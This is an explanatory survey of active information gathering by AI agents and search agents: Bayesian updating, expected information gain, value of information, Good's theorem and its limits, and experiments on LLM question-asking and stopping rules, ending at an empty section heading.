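# Active information gathering by AI agents before answering, compared with answering from a fixed input

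## What it means for an AI system to choose its own inputs

In active gathering, an AI system chooses one or more questions, searches, tests or views and receives their results before answering. For example, a medical program might ask a patient about symptoms and order a blood test before naming a disease. In fixed-input inference, the system answers from an input that someone else chose and that does not change while the system works, as when the program names a disease after reading a finished case summary. Roboticists, statisticians and decision analysts have studied active gathering for decades, and the public now encounters it in language models that run their own web searches.

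Suppose a car owner leaves a mechanic a note saying only that the car will not start. The note fits a flat battery, a broken starter motor and an empty tank equally well, so a mechanic who has to answer from it can only name the most common cause. A mechanic who can ask questions and run tests can narrow down the cause, using each result to choose the next check. If the engine only clicks, GEICO's *What To Do If Your Car Won't Start*, an insurer's advice page, recommends turning on the headlights. Bright lights rule out the battery and point to the starter or a bad connection, while very dim ones point to the battery. If the engine cranks normally but does not fire, an empty tank is more likely, and testing the headlights would reveal little.

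*Turning Flowchart into Dialog* (2023) includes a machine-written conversation, based on a repair flowchart, about a car that won't start. Five answers narrow the problem to the ignition wiring or the voltage regulator: the starter cranks, the engine does not fire, no spark reaches the plugs, no spark leaves the ignition coil, and the coil does not get its 12 volts.

In most current systems, the inputs are chosen by a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. The text the model receives is called the prompt. A tool call is a piece of the model's output that the surrounding software carries out as a command, such as a web search, before adding the result to the prompt. A search agent is a language model that decides when and what to search, often several times. *SearchArt* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research and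 Gemini Deep Research among the products that work this way, and contrasts them with models that answer mainly from what they learned in training.

### The gathering loop

Troubleshooting programs and search agents run versions of the same loop:

1. Hold a provisional view of the answer, based on the information so far.
2. Decide whether that view is good enough to answer with. If so, answer and stop.
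3. If not, choose a query, which is any single request for information: a question to a person, a search, a test or a change of view.
4. Read the observation, which is whatever comes back.
5. Revise the provisional view and return to step 2.

The full sequence of queries, observations and final answer is the agent's trajectory.

Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, give the loop a mathematical form. Their subject is the problem of deciding which facts to pay for about one particular case. The provisional view is a probability for each possible answer y, given the facts s seen so far. When a new observation o arrives, Bayes' rule revises it:

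p(y | s, o) = p(o | s, y) × p(y | s) / p(o | s)

MSBNx's *Diagnosis and Troubleshooting*, the introduction to a Microsoft fault-finding program, gives a 99.9% chance that the car's lights work when the battery is good. Suppose that they also work 5% of the time when the battery is flat, and that the mechanic starts out 40% sure that it is flat. That probability falls to about 3% if the lights come on and rises above 99% if they stay dark.

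Choosing a query is harder than updating beliefs afterward, because the agent has to judge an observation before seeing it. Theorists score a query by its expected information gain, which is how much it should reduce uncertainty on average, or by its value of information, which is how much it should improve the final decision on average. The choice also depends on cost. In the MSBNx example, looking at the lights costs $1, while the only way to test the fuel pump is to replace it for $100. Pumps are bad only 2% of the time, so the agent checks the lights first.

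The rule by which an agent ends gathering and answers is its stopping rule. In the formulation of Aronsson and colleagues, stopping is simply one more action, available at every turn beside the remaining queries. The aim is to minimise the average of

loss from a wrong answer + α × cost of the queries

where α sets how heavily cost weighs against accuracy. A hard budget can also cap the spending on any one case. This arrangement puts an unusual demand on the part of the system that gives the answer: it has to cope with any combination of known and missing facts, since nobody can say in advance which ones the agent will have when it stops.

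Search agents follow the same steps but don't need to calculate a probability for each answer. In *Agentic-R* (2026), the model writes out what information is still missing, issues a search query, receives passages of text and repeats this until it judges the information sufficient. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the agent's options to three: search the web, open a page, or stop. The model's text and internal state hold its provisional view. The agent often stops when the model judges that it has enough information, or when it reaches a limit on the number of searches. It can therefore stop too early, or keep searching long after the answer is settled, while working as designed.

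### What an agent can query

An agent has three kinds of source: people, stored documents, and the physical or simulated world.

People know things that nobody has written down. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, give the example of a travel agent, who cannot plan a trip without asking about the client's budget, preferences and free time. But people may not know the answer or understand the question. In the sample conversation about the car, the owner cannot say whether spark reaches the plugs until the agent explains how to check. People can also mislead, and Zhou and colleagues' detective puzzles include suspects who disrupt the questioning.

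To retrieve a stored document, an agent usually has to choose a search query and then pick which page to open from the ranked list of titles and short extracts that the search engine returns. The query also contains less than the agent knows. *AgentIR* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of ordinary retrieval, because the search engine receives a few words without the reasoning that led to them.

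An AI system can answer some questions only by acting on the thing it is studying. Bajcsy (1989), in *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, argued that a robot facing a heap of objects cannot tell by looking alone whether two touching objects can be separated, unless it already knows a great deal about them, so it has to push or pull them. Acting on something can also change it, which makes earlier observations out of date. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994), in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, describe an early program for diagnosing cars that handles this by discarding, after each repair, any observation that the repair could have altered.

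Experimenters often replace all three sources with simulations. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had a second language model play the suspects. Simulation makes tests cheap and repeatable, but a simulated suspect or patient may be more cooperative or consistent than a real one.

### Origins in active perception

The idea came into AI through robot vision. *Revisiting active perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2017) traces it to the doctoral dissertation of Tenenbaum, a member of the team behind Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s and early 1970s. In Tenenbaum's system, the computer adjusted the camera's settings to suit whatever it was trying to recognise. The idea then received fairly little attention until the 1980s. In *Active Perception*, Bajcsy (1988) objected that most machine perception still analysed whatever images it was given. "We do not just see, we look," she wrote.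 People turn their heads, refocus and put on spectacles, and Bajcsy wanted machines to control their sensors in the same way, guided by their current interpretation of the scene. The word "active" refers to this control. Engineers also call radar an active sensor because it sends out a signal, but a system can use an ordinary camera for active perception if it moves the camera for a reason.

Yiannis Aloimonos and two co-authors made a mathematical case for the approach in 1988. A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the data change that solution only slightly. Otherwise it is ill-posed. Recovering an object's shape from the shading in a single image is ill-posed, because many combinations of shape, surface and lighting produce the same picture. An observer that moves gets more images, and the way its motion relates them adds constraints that rule out most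 of the candidates. Bajcsy and colleagues summarise the result as showing that problems that are ill-posed and nonlinear for a passive observer can become well-posed and linear for an active one. The owner's note about the car is ill-posed in a looser sense, because several faults fit it and thinking more about the note won't show which one is present.

The 1988 result concerns the geometry of scenes. It establishes that the extra views contain enough information, but not that a given machine will pick good views or interpret them correctly. Fermüller and Aloimonos later criticised most studies of that period, including Aloimonos's own paper, for using activity only to make the old reconstruction problems solvable.

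By 2017 the definition had become more demanding. Bajcsy and colleagues define an active perceiver as one that has a reason to sense, and then chooses what to sense, and how, when and where. In their example, a robot making a salad cannot find the knife because a bowl hides it. A better knife detector would not help because the knife is not in the image, so the robot has to move itself or the bowl. They exclude any control loop that a designer has fixed in advance. Aronsson and colleagues, by contrast, count any decision tree as a valid gathering policy, since its later questions depend on the earlier answers. The car flowchart therefore qualifies under Aronsson and colleagues' definition, but arguably not under Bajcsy and colleagues'.

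Active gathering differs from the similarly named active learning, a training method in which the learner picks which examples a person should label. *Active Feature Acquisition with Generative Surrogate Models* (2020) distinguishes the two by timing: in active learning, the system makes queries during training to build a better model, while in feature acquisition it makes them afterwards to judge one case better. With cars, an active learner would pick which old repair records an expert should label, and those labels would help with every later car. An agent that gathers information actively would pick what to ask about the car in the garage, and the answers need not help with any other. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023) points out that some researchers have also used "active feature acquisition" for choosing training data.

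### What reliability means

In this comparison of active gathering with fixed-input inference, a reliable system answers correctly, does so consistently when it repeats the same task, expresses confidence that matches its accuracy, and declines to answer when the facts are missing. The usual benchmark score measures only correctness.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer ways to measure most of the rest, though they treat accuracy separately and add robustness and safety. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate p on each task, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. They also compare the order of actions between runs, which matters for an active agent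 because two runs can reach the same answer from different evidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends measuring the whole trajectory as well as the result.

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated system can still be poor at telling its good answers from its bad ones. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

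Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Calibration improved noticeably over that period, but consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and therefore active information gathering, overall reliability barely improved, and some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures. The tests used only one agent design per benchmark, so another design might have produced different results.

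If the note about the car does not settle the cause, a fixed-input system should decline to answer, and a test that marks this as a failure rewards guessing. An active agent can ask for more information, so it should decline only if the queries it can make have failed to settle the cause.

### Four comparisons

Whether active gathering is more reliable depends on the baseline. In the no-gathering comparison, the baseline is the same model answering immediately from the same starting input, which tests whether gathering helps the model at all. If that input lacks a necessary fact, the agent should easily outperform the baseline, so a large gain may mostly reflect how much information the experimenter withheld. A worse result than the baseline is more surprising and suggests that the observations misled the model or that it handled them badly.

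The full-information comparison is between an agent that must find the facts it needs and the same model given all of them at the start. Zhou and colleagues call these conditions active and passive reasoning. The comparison measures how much worse the model does when it has to find the facts itself. On the same task, an agent can do better than the same model without information gathering but worse than the model with full information, so two accurate reports of one experiment can seem to disagree about whether active gathering works.

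Neither comparison separates the effect of choosing observations from the effect of the information they provide. The same-observations comparison does this by testing the agent against a model that receives observations it did not choose. If those observations are the ones the agent gathered, the comparison is called "yoked". If the yoked model does just as well as the agent, the agent's advantage came from the observations, and choosing them added nothing. Giving the model observations chosen by an expert or a random procedure instead shows how good the agent's choices were.

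The fixed-retrieval comparison is closest to the decision a company faces when it builds a product. It measures the agent against a pipeline that fetches documents once by a set rule and then answers. *SafeSearch* (2025) includes one such pipeline, which sends the user's exact words to Google and passes the results to a model, and another system in which the model writes its own queries. Both have outside documents, so the comparison tests whether it helps to let the model control the search. The agent usually also runs more searches and uses more computation, and any gain may come partly from that.

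The measured benefit of choosing inputs adaptively depends on the baseline, as Heckerman and colleagues' car-troubleshooting program shows. At each step the program could inspect something, repair a part or call for service, and it chose by expected cost. It looked one extra observation ahead because a full plan was impractical. Even five components and three possible observations give a decision tree with nearly 340,000 endpoints. Over 1,000 simulated breakdowns, the program spent $154 on average, compared with $298 for repairing parts in a fixed order and $457 for repairing them at random. A planner given the cause from the start, which corresponds to the full-information comparison, spent $127. Choosing adaptively therefore saved $144 against the fixed order, and having to find the fault added $27. The simulated cars came from the same probability model that the program used, so its probabilities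 for each test result were correct by construction.

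## What theory predicts about choosing observations

Heckerman and colleagues simulated an idealised reasoner who knows how likely every observation is, reads each one correctly and acts on it sensibly. Statisticians and philosophers have studied this case in general terms. Information that takes no time or resources to gather never makes such a reasoner's decisions worse on average. AI agents only partly fit this description, and where they don't, extra information can lead to worse answers.

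### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed scoring an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty. Lindley took the measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For an unknown answer y, the uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

H(y) = − Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

where Σ means a sum over all the possible answers. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a query q is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the observation o:

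EIG(q) = H(y) − Σ p(o | q) × H(y | o, q)

A mechanic who thinks there is a 40% chance that the battery is flat has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Looking at the headlights would reduce this to 0.13 bits on average, a gain of 0.84 bits. Learning the state of the fuel pump, which is rarely at fault, would gain only 0.14 bits.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field, give an equivalent formula:

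EIG(q) = average of log₂ [ p(o | y, q) / p(o | q) ]

The average is over the possible answers and observations. A query scores well if the agent cannot predict the observation now but could if it knew the answer. Tossing a coin scores zero, however unpredictable the result, because knowing the fault would not help the agent predict how the coin will land. The average reduction in uncertainty cannot be negative, but a single observation can leave the agent less certain than before, as when a surprising test result casts doubt on an obvious diagnosis.

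Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to make decisions. An agent that has to act on its answer needs a second measure, because some uncertainties matter much more than others.

### Value of information

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, supplied that measure in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 article that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard pointed out that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's theory assigns them the same information. The value of information also takes account of the consequences. Let U(a, y) be how good action a turns out to be if y is the truth, and let max over a mean the best available action. Then

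VOI(q) = Σ p(o | q) × [max over a of Σ p(y | o, q) × U(a, y)] − [max over a of Σ p(y) × U(a, y)]

The first part is what the agent expects to achieve by looking and then acting, and the second is what it expects to achieve by acting immediately.

In Howard's example, a firm bids for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely. The firm's best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. If a clairvoyant told the firm its cost, it could adjust the bid and expect 28/96. That information is worth 1/96, and no cost accountant's estimate could be worth more, since the clairvoyant removes all uncertainty about the cost.

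The same calculation for the lowest rival bid gives 27/96, so a firm with money for one investigation should study its rivals. Knowing both quantities is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, even though the quantities are independent. With both, the firm can also avoid every contract that would pay less than the work costs. An agent that values its queries one at a time can therefore underrate queries whose answers are worth more together than separately.

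### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that, for an ideal reasoner, free information never has negative value. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bet on a racehorse should rest on all the evidence about the horse, when a probability based on part of the evidence is also correct relative to that part. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and to Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics. Ramsey had already proved a version in a note from the 1920s, published posthumously as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

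The proof needs only a rearrangement of the two parts of Howard's formula. By Bayes' rule, p(o) × p(y | o) equals p(y) × p(o | y), so the expected results are

- acting at once: max over a of Σ over o of Σ over y of p(y) × p(o | y) × U(a, y)
- looking first: Σ over o of [max over a of Σ over y of p(y) × p(o | y) × U(a, y)]

The two formulas differ only in where "max over a" appears. An agent that acts at once must pick one action for every possible observation, while an agent that looks first can pick a different action for each. The second agent can still pick the same action every time, so its expected payoff is never lower, and it is higher unless a single action is best for every observation.

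The result holds only on average. A mechanic who would have guessed right may be misled by a test and guess wrong. The result also doesn't account for the resources that queries use. If queries do use resources, an ideal agent should stop when no further series of queries is worth what it would use.

*The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) sets out the proof's other assumptions. Looking must not change the thing observed, as it does in a film Skyrms recalls, where Costello is sure a match is dry because he lit it earlier. The agent must also expect to update its beliefs correctly, unlike a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Finally, it must expect to choose the best action afterwards, which rules out a compulsive loser.

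The model also has to be correct. The proof uses only the agent's own probabilities, so it shows that the agent should expect to gain. An agent whose probabilities are badly wrong will also expect to gain, but may lose. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without the proof's presuppositions.

The theorem also implies that, in the full-information comparison, an active agent can at best match a model that starts with every relevant fact, provided both reason ideally and reading uses no resources. The model already has everything the agent could find, and more.

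### Four faults and three tests

Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults. Test A separates faults 1 and 2 from faults 3 and 4. Test B is positive only for fault 1, and test C only for fault 3. Without a test, an agent names the right fault 25% of the time.

If all the tests are exact, a fixed pair raises this to 75%. For instance, A and B together identify faults 1 and 2 but leave faults 3 and 4 tied, so the agent has to guess between them. An agent that runs A first and uses the result to choose its second test finds the fault every time. It runs B if A shows that the fault is 1 or 2, and C if A shows that it is 3 or 4, so a third test would add nothing.

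Now suppose that A is wrong 10% of the time, and that the agent knows this:

| Tests | Right answers if all tests are exact | Right answers if A is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Best fixed pair | 75% | 75% |
| A, then B or C as A suggests | 100% | 90% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 95% |

The best fixed pair is now B and C, which does not use A. The adaptive agent answers correctly whenever A's result is correct. With all three tests, B and C identify faults 1 and 3 whatever A shows, so A's errors matter only for faults 2 and 4.

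Here, choosing tests adaptively works better than using any fixed set of the same size. An ideal planner can never do worse than such a set, because it could always run the same tests. It can still do worse than having all the results, since a test it skipped might have corrected an error. With the unreliable A, active gathering is 15 percentage points better than the best fixed pair and 5 points worse than having all the results.

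To reach 90%, the agent has to plan ahead, because A is useful mostly for showing which test to run next. Alone, the unreliable A provides 0.53 bits of information, and B provides 0.81. An agent that always picks the most informative next test will therefore start with B and, if B is negative, continue with C. It ends up at 75%, no better than the fixed pair. An agent that picks the test that most improves its immediate guess also starts with B, because B raises the chance of a right answer to 50% and A only to 45%.

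The example also shows that information gain tracks accuracy only loosely. Over two steps, starting with A gains 1.52 bits and running B and C gains 1.50, but their accuracy differs by 15 points.

Rainforth and colleagues identify this short-sightedness as a general flaw of the traditional method, which maximises the expected gain of one step at a time. On average, the gains of the steps add up to the total gain, so it is better to look for a policy that maximises the total. A policy is a rule that chooses the next query based on everything seen so far. Such a policy is hard to find, because calculating even a single query's expected gain usually requires an average inside another average. An agent that does this calculation during an experiment may be too slow to be useful.

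One solution, deep adaptive design, does most of the computation in advance. Engineers train a neural network on simulated experiments to learn a policy, which can then choose each query almost instantly. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks have chosen better experiments than the one-step method. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) uses the same total-gain objective. But the simulations come from a model of the world, so the accuracy of that model limits how good the policy can be.

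### Wrong models and misread results

Suppose the agent wrongly believes test A is exact. It still runs A and then B or C, and it is right whenever A is right. If A is wrong more than 25% of the time, the agent does worse than the fixed pair of B and C, yet it reports complete confidence in every answer.

The agent cannot discover the mistake from its own tests. If the true fault is 1 and A wrongly points to 3 or 4, the agent runs C, gets a negative result and concludes that the fault is 4, which fits both results. Test B would have come back positive and contradicted A, but the agent had no reason to run it. An agent that ran all three tests would find a contradiction in half of the cases where A is wrong. A fixed set of tests can therefore include a check that an efficient agent skips as redundant.

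Rainforth and colleagues warn that this kind of experimental design, especially when adaptive, can go seriously wrong when no setting of the model matches reality. They suggest that simple rules of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) concerns a related hazard, in which a learner picks unrepresentative samples and draws distorted conclusions from them.

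Free information can be harmful if the agent misreads it, even when the agent's model of the machine is right. Suppose a mechanic knows from experience that the battery is at fault in 95% of cases like this one, and the starter motor in the other 5%. A test would show which part is at fault, but the mechanic misreads it 10% of the time and always trusts the reading. The mechanic would be right 95% of the time by skipping the test and answering "battery", but is right only 90% of the time with the test.

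The test would do no harm if the agent updated its beliefs correctly. A reading that points to the starter should lower the probability of a flat battery only to 68%, so "battery" would remain the best answer and accuracy would stay at 95%, consistent with Good's theorem. A language model can therefore give a worse answer after looking something up if it trusts a weak source more than its own well-founded belief.

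### Stopping early and searching selectively

An agent can also go wrong by searching until it finds a source that agrees with it. Suppose it has a hunch about a yes-or-no question and consults independent sources that are each right 60% of the time, stopping at the first that agrees or after five. It will find support 99% of the time if the hunch is right and 92% of the time if the hunch is wrong.

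Finding support is therefore almost no evidence for the hunch. Someone who starts out undecided and learns only that the search succeeded should move from 50% to about 52% in favour of it. If a single source had been chosen in advance, to be reported whatever it said, its support would have justified moving to 60%. The error is forgetting the sources that disagreed. Someone who counts every source consulted, and knows how reliable they are, will reach the right probability whatever made the search end, but a reader who sees only the final citation can't do this.

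Selective search means choosing queries that are unlikely to produce unwelcome answers. In the example of the four faults with exact tests, suppose test A has narrowed the possibilities to faults 1 and 2, and the agent suspects fault 2. Test C would be negative under either fault, so its expected information gain is zero, even though the result would fit the agent's suspicion. Test B could prove the agent wrong. An agent that searches the web for evidence in favour of its answer makes a similar mistake if it would have found such pages whether or not the answer was true.

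Statisticians face the same trouble when they choose an analysis after looking at the data. Suppose an analyst has 100 repair records, each showing one of two equally common faults and 100 yes-or-no details unrelated to the fault. The analyst reverses each detail that matches the fault in half or fewer of the records, then predicts the fault by a majority vote of all 100 details. The predictions will be right for about 79% of these records but only about 50% of new cars, which is no better than chance.

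The usual protection is a holdout set, a part of the data that the analyst puts aside and uses only to check a finished result. This works for one check, but an analyst who then adjusts the result and checks again starts to fit the holdout set too, as in the example. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst may do anything with the main data but can use the holdout set only through an algorithm that checks hypotheses and reveals little about the holdout data.

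The protection comes from keeping the exchange short. Receiving b yes-or-no answers can lead the analyst to at most 2^b different final hypotheses, and a statistician can allow for that number. The 100 answers in the repair example permit 2^100 hypotheses, far too many for 100 records to test. In an experiment on artificial data, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* shows that reusing an ordinary holdout set is dangerous and that the remedy works.

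Dwork and colleagues wrote about data analysts, but their reasoning also applies to search agents. An agent that gets an idea from several web pages and then cites those pages as confirmation has not tested the idea. It needs evidence that played no part in suggesting it.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

The agents described so far misjudge what they receive. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different error, in which a model draws a false conclusion from its own choice before any observation arrives. This error can affect any model that learns to act by predicting what an expert would do, and language models learn largely by predicting text people have written.

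In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices, which don't show what the expert knew. The model works perfectly as a predictor. After the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In its training data, whoever opened box 1 knew that the prize was inside. The model therefore assigns a probability of 100% to finding the prize there, when the true probability is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

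To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, a choice that came from outside the process that produced the records. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a) marks an intervention:

- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

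The second formula omits P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a, because the choice of a is evidence about θ only if an expert made it. The model can still learn from what happens after it acts.

Ortega and colleagues then simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs they show. In one of them, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was pulling the best arm almost every time by the end of all three runs.

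The probabilities explain why the model did not correct itself after failures. When it pulls arm 3, it treats the pull as evidence that an expert favours arm 3, which multiplies the odds in favour of that arm over any other by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull then gives no reward, the odds should fall by a factor of three, which still leaves them twice as high as before the pull.

Six short runs on an artificial problem cannot show how often this happens in practice. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations reveal the hidden fact clearly, and serious when observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more. Good queries therefore partly solve the problem, but a search agent's queries are also text that the model has written. If it searches for "how to replace a faulty alternator", the phrase enters its prompt, and the model may later treat the faulty alternator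 as something it was told.

Training can address the problem. Ortega and colleagues propose a method in which the model acts and an expert then shows what they would have done in the same situation. The model learns from the expert's choice and does not treat its own as correct. This requires an expert who is available during training and knows the hidden facts. How to get the same result from recorded demonstrations alone was an open problem when they wrote.

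Good's theorem can also fail when actions really are evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it reveals about the world, recommends taking the closed box alone. Skyrms adds a free look inside the closed box before the choice. Followers of the theory know that once they look, they will take both boxes whatever they see, and that taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty, so they refuse to look.

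### The argument that understanding requires action

In the arguments so far, action is a way of getting better evidence. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) go further in *Generating meaning*, arguing that genuine understanding requires action and that generative AI lacks such understanding because its models are passive.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience. According to *Active inference goes to school*, which applies the theory to education, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise its expectations or act to change what it senses. According to *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, such a system selects actions by weighing both how useful the outcome would be and how much uncertainty the action would remove. This reduction in uncertainty is an information gain of the kind Lindley proposed, so a system that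 follows the theory gathers information as part of everything it does.

Both a brain and a generative AI system contain a model that can produce predictions. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that a living creature's model also has to capture and control how its actions affect what it senses, because its survival depends on this. Each action tests the model. For example, an infant who pushes a cup finds out whether the cup moves as expected. A model trained on text learns how people describe pushing cups, but it gets no feedback from a real cup when its prediction is wrong. Pezzulo and colleagues think these constant tests are the foundation for understanding what words and images are about.

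The best reply accepts most of this picture and comes from *Predictive Minds*, which appeared before their article. It describes language models as unusual active inference systems that lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects of the action. The paper attributes this lack to how people built and used the models at the time, and gives reasons why the loop might soon close. If it does, the paper expects consequences including greater self-awareness in the models and a drive to change the world to make their predictions come true.

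Agents that use tools now get some feedback from their own actions. A coding agent tests a prediction when it runs its program and reads the error message. A search agent does less, because it chooses which text to read but does not act on the things the text describes. What either agent learns usually lasts only for the current task, unless engineers use the trajectory for further training.

Pezzulo and colleagues could answer that such loops are still not anchored to a body whose survival is at stake. Whether this is a problem depends on why the body matters. If it matters because action tests predictions, software that acts and observes the results can have the same benefit, and text about other people's experiments may supply some of it second-hand. But more searching will not help if the body matters because only a living thing has something to lose. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes,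 as a middle position, that the drive to reduce expected surprise could give an artificial agent a standard of its own, so that information would mean something to the agent itself. It also raises the objection that a program might model such independence without having it, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence.

An experiment could check the claim about testing predictions by training one model on observations it chooses and a second, yoked model on the same observations. If the first model learned no more than the second, the benefit of action would seem to lie in the observations it produces, at least for the abilities measured.

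## Experiments on choosing questions and deciding when to stop

Lindley's and Howard's formulas require a list of possible answers and a probability for each, which a language model does not provide by itself. The simplest agents work without these and just prompt the model to ask questions and to answer when it is ready. More elaborate designs add a calculation outside the model, or train the model to gather information better.

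### Prompting alone

Prompted models often waste questions. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (ICLR 2026), Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) tested them on a version of Battleship in which the player finds hidden ships by asking yes-or-no questions and firing at squares. Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, could already have worked out the answers to 18.5% of its questions, so those questions had an expected information gain of zero. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the share was 14.6%. Both models used nearly all of their 15 questions, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start. Human players and GPT-5, a stronger model, asked about eight and saved some for later in the game.

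A prompted agent also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual rules, the simplest of which is to ask a fixed number of questions. GPT-4.1's success rate at identifying one of 100 animals rose from 24% after five questions to 87% after 20. When it predicted which flight a traveller would prefer, the third and fourth questions added very little. A number that suits one task can therefore waste the user's time on another or stop the agent too soon.

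Under another rule, the model states its confidence after each reply and stops asking questions once that confidence passes a threshold the designer sets. With a 90% threshold, GPT-4.1 stopped after 8.5 questions on average and named the right animal only 59% of the time, so its stated confidence was much higher than its accuracy. The designer can raise the threshold, but the best setting differs between tasks.

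Allowed to decide when to stop, GPT-4.1 asked 17.8 questions per animal and was right 68% of the time, compared with 77% when the number of questions was fixed at 15.

### Sampling candidate answers

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, an ICLR 2025 paper, suspected that language models are better at proposing answers than at judging questions. Their method uses the model for the first job and simple arithmetic for the second:

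1. Sample a set of candidate answers that fit everything learned so far, such as 20 animals.
2. Have the model propose several questions, such as five.
3. Predict the reply to each question for each candidate.
4. Score each question by its expected information gain, treating all candidates as equally likely.
5. Ask the question with the highest score.
6. Record the reply, discard the candidates that contradict it, and return to step 1.

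If each candidate gives a definite reply, the score depends only on how the question divides the candidates. Suppose that the sample contains 20 animals, ten of them mammals and two of them native to Australia. The scores are then

- "Is it a mammal?": −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit
- "Is it native to Australia?": −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits
- "Does it need oxygen?": 0 bits, because all 20 animals give the same reply

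The agent asks whether the animal is a mammal. More generally, the best yes-or-no question is the one that comes closest to halving the candidates.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tried this on a ten-question version of Twenty Questions with 15 target animals. The agent had no list to choose from, and a second model answered its questions. After each answer, the agent ranked ten guesses by likelihood, and its score depended on the right animal's rank. With GPT-3.5, the method clearly beat both a model that simply asked a question and a model that wrote five questions and picked the one it thought best. The lead was much smaller with the more capable GPT-4o-mini.

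Treating the candidates as equally likely worked considerably better than using the model's probability estimates for each animal. The model assigned some animals higher probabilities for reasons unrelated to the game, and its questions then concentrated on those animals.

The method also depends on the candidates fitting the earlier replies. As the game went on, the model proposed more animals that contradicted those replies. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore had the model check every candidate against every earlier reply, and its final guesses were better with this check than without it.

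A second experiment used programming tasks, where a computer can do the checking. The agent had to write a function from a short and possibly ambiguous description. The candidates were complete programs, and a "question" was a test input for which the user would supply the correct output. The agent ran all its candidates on each proposed input and asked about the one for which their outputs were most evenly split. Over 48 tasks, with up to four questions each, programs written after these questions passed more of the hidden tests than programs written after ordinary prompted questions. The advantage was again smaller for more capable models.

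In Kobalczyk and colleagues' experiments, the agent asked a fixed number of questions. They left the problem of how it should recognise that it has asked enough to later research. Their method also calls the model many more times than prompting does, but they consider the extra computation small compared with the value of a user's reply.

### Looking several questions ahead

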